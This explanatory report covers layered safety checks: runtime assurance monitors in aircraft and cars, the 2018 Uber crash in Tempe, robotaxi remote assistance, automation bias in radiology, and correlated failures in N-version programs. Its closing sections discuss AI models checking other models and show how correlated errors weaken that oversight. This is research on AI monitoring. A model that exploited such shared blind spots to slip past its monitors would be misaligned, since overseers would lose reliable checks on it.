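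The backup must bring the system to a state where it can stay safe. A car can stop, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can circle in clear airspace. The F-16's pull-up does not by itself lead to such a state, because somebody has to fly the jet afterwards. In Arizona, the student regained consciousness during the recovery.

The system has to start in a safe state, and the monitor and the switch have to work. The backup does not always need to be verified. In one design, an unverified program proposes escape routes and the monitor checks each one. If the program fails to find a new route, the vehicle follows the last one that passed.

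The monitor protects only against the dangers engineers have written into it, and protections against different dangers can conflict. An aircraft with separate monitors for the ground and for a no-fly zone may have to enter the zone to avoid hitting the ground. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. A single monitor that covers both dangers could sometimes find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to build.

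### Learned controllers

The F-16's record is only indirect evidence that this design can make a learned controller safe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. The system also backs up a trained pilot, who seldom needs it, rather than a learned controller.

A real monitor will sometimes fail, so it matters a great deal how rarely it has to step in. Twelve aircraft saved in about twelve years is roughly one a year. With a miss rate of 2%, the fleet would lose one aircraft about every 50 years. If the same monitor guarded a learned controller that came as close to the ground once a day, the fleet would lose one about every 50 days. A learned controller might also reach states in which the monitor performs worse than it does with human pilots. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime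 assurance should add to confidence in the complex controller and cannot replace all of it.

Using the monitor during training as well can reduce the number of interventions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers call such a monitor a shield. It blocks unsafe actions while the program is still learning.

Recent work extends the idea from single manoeuvres to whole journeys. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier systems for self-driving vehicles mostly checked whether the next movement would cause a collision or leave the road. Its monitor checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. For example, a delivery vehicle might turn onto an empty road with no risk of a crash but then lack the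 charge to finish its route. As at the wall, the monitor rejects a command that would leave no acceptable way to continue. But a journey is harder to predict than a braking distance, and an unexpected road closure could make a route impossible after the monitor has approved it.

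## The self-driving test car that relied on its safety driver, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Volvo's automatic emergency braking could have taken over when a collision was near, like the monitors used in runtime assurance, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. That left the employee in the driver's seat as the only fail-safe, and she was not watching the road.

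### The last six seconds

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline, mostly from the car's own recordings.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified the woman | What the car or driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | Not yet detected | The driver looked down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Kept going |
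| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, not moving | Kept going |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Kept going |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, soon expected to continue along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Detected an emergency and held back braking for one second |
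| About 1 | 43 mph | Bicycle | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Bicycle | The driver turned the wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

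Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression", and had added it because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take very hard or abrupt braking, and it gave the software time to check that the hazard was real. The driver was supposed to take over if it was, but she got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

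The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. On that road it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. When the delay ended, less than 4 metres remained, and full braking would have cut the speed at impact only from 39 mph to about 36. The designers of the F-16's automatic pull-up also made their system wait to avoid false alarms, but they ended the wait while the plane could still recover.

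### The braking system that Uber switched off

Volvo's system used its own radar and camera to detect vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Volvo and Uber had agreed that it should switch off when the car was under computer control, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems.

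Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's speed and angle of crossing. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided the woman in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Its main advantage was that it would have acted immediately, and slowing the car also gave the woman time to walk clear.

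The simulation probably overstates the system's performance, since Volvo ran it and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. But Britain's Thatcham Research got a similar result on a closed course, where a standard car of the same model either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's system would therefore probably have prevented the death or at least made the impact much less severe, although 17 out of 20 is not a reliable success rate.

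Engineers were able to resolve the technical conflict between Uber's and Volvo's systems. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing, it had changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and both systems then ran together. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false hard braking. However, it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

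### A driver who had stopped watching

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two employees, one at the wheel watching the road and the other noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, gave both jobs to the driver and used the freed staff to run more cars. The second employee could have noticed a hazard or a colleague looking at a phone, although the role was not mainly a safety check. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining driver more to do.

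Uber's rules banned phones and required drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. In Tempe, the driver's phone streamed a television programme for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no activity at the time.

Uber had a camera facing the driver but rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

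Unlike the Patriot crews, the driver in Tempe had no wrong answer to defer to, because the software gave her no information until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Having her judge each situation before seeing the computer's answer, a remedy for deference, would not have helped. She looked down throughout the trip, so her lapses do not seem to have depended on the software's errors. In the formula for joint failure, the correlation ρ may have been close to zero, but her own error rate was very high.

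The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that she was bound to lose vigilance after completing the same route more than 70 times without incident. The NTSB's own finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures partly supports him. She still chose to break the rules by watching television, but a driver without a phone might also have stopped paying attention.

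### Attention and the time needed to take over

Investigators measured the driver's attention from video of her face. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel about half a kilometre at 45 mph. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, including seven times for at least three seconds.

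The NTSB describes this as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. It cites experiments on simulated industrial control and air traffic control, and earlier research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare. It had also found that inattention and overreliance contributed to crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, both involving cars that could steer and brake but needed constant supervision. Improving the software may therefore improve safety less than expected. If a better system has half as many emergencies but its driver misses twice the share of them, the number of crashes stays the same.

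Breaks and shift limits may help, but Uber allowed its drivers to go without a break for longer than people can stay attentive. Before the crash, they could go 4.5 hours without a compulsory break. Uber later reduced this to two hours, four times the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited for sustained watching.

The recordings also show how quickly this driver could take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was handing back control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. In the emergency, she turned the wheel about one second after looking up and braked at about 1.7 seconds. These are single measurements from one person, and a routine handover is less urgent than a pedestrian in the road. But all three times are much longer than 0.2 seconds, so an alert that close to impact was of little use.

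The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking, depending on whether they noticed her while the car was still leaving a bend. Volvo's warning alone might not have been enough for a driver who was looking away. It would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, and the car had to be braking at full force by about 1.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. That would have left about 1.3 seconds to react, less than the 1.7 seconds this driver took to brake after looking up. Braking too late to stop could still have reduced the force of the impact.

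### What each safeguard can catch

The case for a human supervisor during testing is that unfinished software will make mistakes its developers did not foresee. A person can recognise a pedestrian whom the software has labelled an unknown object, and can notice that the car is about to turn into a closed road or is misreading a police officer's signals. An emergency braking system detects only obstacles ahead, within a limited range and below a certain speed, so it would let a car drive through a red light if nothing was in the way.

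Automatic braking can act within a fraction of a second and, unlike a safety driver, does not get bored. It also works without a diagnosis of what has gone wrong in the main software. In Tempe it would have had its own sensors and its own way of recognising people, so Uber's tracking errors would not have affected it. Both systems still depended on the same brakes, and some conditions, such as heavy rain, could have impaired both sets of sensors.

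A safety driver and an automatic braking system work best together because they fail for different reasons. Suppose a driver misses 34% of emergencies, the share of time this driver spent looking down, and the braking system fails to prevent 15% of collisions, as in Volvo's simulation. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail in about 5% of emergencies. The true figure could be much higher, because attentive drivers also make mistakes and the simulation covered only one type of crash.

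Uber restored both safeguards after the crash and put a second employee back in each car, this time explicitly to help watch the road. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB recommended that Arizona approve tests only after experts had reviewed the developer's plan for dealing with inattentive drivers.

### Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

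Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025. By March 2026, people in more than 20 cities could pay for a robotaxi ride with no safety driver. Companies still use safety drivers for testing. Waymo, Google's sister company, planned to start its German tests with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

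The people who support driverless cars mostly work in remote centres. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to the website Human Progress, but has since relaxed the rule. The ratios are hard to compare because Waymo's staff do not watch the cars. They answer questions that a car sends when its software flags a situation as ambiguous, and the software can reject their advice.

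Remote staff of this kind are not a fail-safe against an imminent collision. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that requests to remote staff are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, since an answer takes seconds (letter published with Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked but still hit a student at low speed, causing minor injuries. The remote assistant became involved only afterwards and, according to the NTSB, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

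The cars therefore have to reach a safe state by themselves. Interiano, an executive at the self-driving truck company Aurora, says its trucks would pull off the road or make another safe manoeuvre if nobody answered a request. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, but only at up to 10 mph, which is enough to move a stranded car but too slow for normal traffic.

A remote assistant can also make things worse. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop signs, then sent remote staff a question about whether the bus had active signals. An assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five cars with human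 drivers also passed the bus illegally.

Here the car deferred to the person. It was already in a safe state, and one wrong answer from that person was enough to make it leave that state. The Three Mile Island accident suggested that stopping a safeguard should be harder than starting one. Similarly, a car that has detected a possible school bus could require stronger evidence before moving off.

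*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff also criticise Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, but this cannot explain a mistake made in Michigan. More importantly, all seven companies they questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that number and a count of wrong answers, nobody outside the companies can calculate how well this check works. No federal standards govern it.

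Crash data are better evidence, and *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. This is substantial evidence that a car can be safe without a person ready to take the wheel, but because the figures cover the whole service, they do not show how much the remote staff contribute.

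California's regulators nevertheless barred driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard" there. Several had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. Remote assistance is a weak safeguard against such errors, because a car that does not recognise a closure may not request help. Waymo has since paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, but it is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. They can catch the software's errors as long as they keep watching the road.

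## Radiologists who see the machine's answer first

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, explains that they work independently and that a consensus meeting or an arbitrator may then settle the case. European guidelines recommend this double reading, but according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few breast radiologists.

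The second reading is blind if the second radiologist cannot see the first one's verdict. A radiologist who knows that a colleague has called an image normal may search it less carefully or dismiss a faint suspicion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Blinding prevents the second radiologist from deferring to the first, but both may still miss the same kinds of abnormality.

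### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each already labelled with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

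| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so those cases alone could not distinguish an expert from a novice who copied it. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still misjudged over half the images.

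Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done without one. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving their answers. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions sway radiologists, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often this happens in a clinic.

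Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers of brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless vessel as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times, but that figure is based on only 30 readings in each condition.

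### Two people in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists had found the same tendency in simulated cockpits more than two decades earlier. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

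The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Skitka calls these omission errors. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students made an average of 3.9 commission errors by following them, although the gauges or map contradicted each one. The aided group still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 compared with 84, so anyone comparing only total scores would have kept the aid.

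The students underestimated the machine's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, knowing that a machine makes mistakes is not enough to make people check a particular answer.

Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both students were responsible for monitoring the instruments. She found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in either kind of error, a result she also published in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

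The second student may have added so little because both had the same aid. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and people often try less hard in a group. Skitka cites an experiment on detecting brief flashes in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. This supports Sagan's worry about guards who know that others are on duty. The participants were students with a few minutes' practice, but Skitka reports that a companion study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

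### Cancers that the AI missed

More recent work has used an AI system's real mistakes. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme examine 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

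False marks had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI marked as suspicious, specificity, the share that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI gave the marked areas scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged that case without AI, and two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Unlike a missing mark, a false one also gives the reader a specific spot to check.

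Taib and colleagues therefore suggest that developers focus on reducing missed cancers. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more, so simply marking more areas would slow radiologists down. The study was small, the radiologists always did the unaided round first, and the researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors, including 14 missed cancers out of 40.

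AI can also direct radiologists' attention to real lesions. In RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists examined images from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they were more accurate and spent longer looking at real lesions, but their total reading time did not clearly change.

The evidence on language models is thinner. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors could consult a model on six written cases. Those whose model gave wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. In another trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. A doctor who copied its answers would have scored higher but provided no check on it. As models improve, deferring to them will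 more often be the better policy for the average case, which makes it harder to persuade people to keep checking for the exceptions.

### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this online with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to make their own decision first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

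| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the suggestion more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs that delayed the suggestion did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the suggestion is better than just waiting for it.

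People did 19 points better when the AI was wrong, but total scores barely changed. The averages imply they did about five points worse when it was right, presumably because they rejected some good suggestions. Participants also found these designs more complex. People generally gave higher ratings to systems they did worse with when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of a safeguard. A 30-second wait would also exceed the 25 seconds that readers in the British study needed for a case without marks.

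The method does not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

The closest test in radiology is *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which ten trainees read 112 examinations without AI, then reconsidered them with its output. They changed 9.7% of their classifications, and the share they recognised of the cases an expert panel judged suspicious rose from 72% to 82%. People who judge first can therefore still benefit from AI. But no group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show how much reading first reduced deference to the AI. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*,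 calls reading first "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on another's answer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Dutch researchers are comparing AI support shown immediately with support shown on request.

### Explanations, training and planted errors

Explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Results were better when people could check sources or notice inconsistencies. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. After the 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing how confident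 the system is (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023), but a confidence figure made no significant difference in the experiment with meals.

Skitka taught some students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These students followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside it had a significant effect. The 44 doctors in the language-model trial had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, and wrong advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether they would have done worse without the training.

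Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that stressing how often an AI was wrong limited its influence more than stressing how often it was right.

Dratsch also proposed making users feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tried this with pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

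Planted errors, which Ghanem recommends, have the least support of the proposed ways to reduce radiologists' deference to AI. The experiments on radiologists and students used errors to measure deference, but did not test whether regular exposure reduces it. Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer mistakes, but this is only a correlation. The evidence better supports using planted errors to measure deference. A hospital could insert known cancers that its AI misses and count how many its radiologists find, though the extra cases would take time to read. Pesapane suggests recording every disagreement between radiologist and AI, which takes one line per case but cannot reveal cancers that both miss.

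### MASAI and the value of a second radiologist

The best evidence for AI support comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

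Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial that Sánchez describes.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
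|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the target but does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

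These results are compatible with the large loss that Taib and colleagues measured. Suppose that using AI lowers a radiologist's detection rate by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI misses. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, the radiologist's detection rate on the rest only has to rise by about 3.6 points to find as many cancers overall as without AI. In the British test set, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, the rate would have to rise by about 17 points. Whether a given amount of deference is harmful overall therefore depends partly on how many cancers the AI misses.

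For most mammograms, then, a second radiologist seems to add no more than the AI does. MASAI doesn't isolate that comparison, because it changed the sorting, the number of readers and the information they saw at the same time. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to isolating it, because its radiologists could not see the AI's results when they read the images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, which still met the trial's standard for being no worse. An independent second reading is still useful, and AI can provide it.

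Under MASAI's sorting, one AI error can weaken two safeguards. If the AI scores a cancer as low risk, the case loses its second radiologist, and the remaining one gets no warning from the AI. The trial's results suggest that the gains elsewhere outweighed this weakness, but it tested one AI system in one country. Pesapane warns that a model's accuracy can decline unnoticed after installation. He also notes that American clinics widely adopted an older generation of detection software before studies of hundreds of thousands of women found no benefit from it.

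### Skill after three months with AI

A doctor who relies on AI may also become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI that marks possible growths helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

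He also describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

Bainbridge predicted this kind of decline in plant operators, but the study is weak evidence that AI caused the decline it found. The examinations were not randomly assigned, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The study also does not show whether the decline lasts.

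If the loss is real, a clinic that always uses AI might still find more adenomas than before. But its doctors would be less able to take over when the system fails, and perhaps less able to notice growths it does not mark. Sánchez proposes regularly auditing how well doctors perform without AI. Doctors could also do some examinations without it, in line with Bainbridge's advice to plant operators, but the patients examined that way would lose the benefit of the higher detection rate. Practising on simulated cases or old recordings might be fairer to patients.

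## Programs and AI models that fail on the same cases

An AI system can be a useful second reader for a radiologist. Whether one machine can usefully check another depends on how often both are wrong on the same cases. Software engineers encountered this question early in N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among the outputs of N separately written programs. Eckhardt and Lee analysed this method.

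Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems that already used a pair of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Both systems went to a safe state when their programs disagreed, but neither reacted if both programs made the same mistake.

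### Twenty-seven programs for one task

To find out how often separately written programs fail on the same cases, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program. It had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, by checking 15 conditions. Many of these were geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more random cases, which they estimated to be equivalent to about 20 years of real use, and compared the results with those of a reference program.

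Individually, the programs were very reliable: six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, while the test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed. Programs from one university often failed on the same cases as programs from the other, so using two universities did not prevent shared failures.

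About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0° but forgot that it could also be 180°. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' mathematics rather than the specification, whose ambiguities had already been exposed in an earlier experiment. Experience did not help much. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared mistakes.

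Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the critics had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that a calculation that assumes programs fail independently will overestimate the reliability of voting among them. They did not claim that voting is useless.

### The same task for AI agents

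Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and test code by themselves (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
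|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million cases | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Cases expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but their failures still coincided almost four times as often as would be expected if they were independent. This was less than the students' tenfold excess, but it does not show that the agents were more diverse, because one very bad program raises the number of coincidences expected by chance. At least two of the 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 cases, compared with fewer than three cases expected under independence.

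Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

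The mistake turned up in programs from different agents and in all three languages. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, they failed on exactly the same cases.

A smaller group of faults came from a rule about angles that programmers could reasonably implement in two ways. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had found no such weaknesses behind the shared faults in their own study. The angle rule supports Ron and colleagues' explanation. The most common mistake, which involved the circle condition, looks more like a result of gaps in the students' mathematics, because that condition is difficult but not ambiguous.

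### What a vote can and cannot correct

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took each group's majority answer. Failures per million cases averaged 387 for a single program and 131 for a group of three. They regard this as strong evidence that voting is worthwhile even when failures are correlated.

Voting improved on single programs, but the improvement depends heavily on the worst program, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Most of its 10,469 failures were on cases the other programs got right, so any two of them could outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, because two programs that compute the wrong circle outvote the one that is right. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, but the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the worst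 group's 419.

Ghanem summarises another experiment from 2026, in which Nogueira and colleagues used 12 models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

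Developers now often use one AI model to check another, for instance to grade its answers or review its code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the mistakes of more than 350 models overlap. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong options would have given 33%. In a second set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company in both sets. They also overlapped more between accurate models than between less accurate ones, even when the accurate models came from different companies and had different designs.

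Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and they don't know its cause. Both studies used models that are now old, so their results show a trend up to 2025, not the present level of overlap.

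As models improve, their errors can become more correlated even as shared errors become rarer, because each model makes fewer errors overall. Suppose two models are each wrong in 20% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.3. By the joint-failure formula, both are wrong in 8.8% of cases, so the second model misses 44% of the first one's errors. If their successors are each wrong in only 5% of cases but have an error correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 3.1% of cases. Fewer errors get through, but the second model now misses 62% of the first one's errors.

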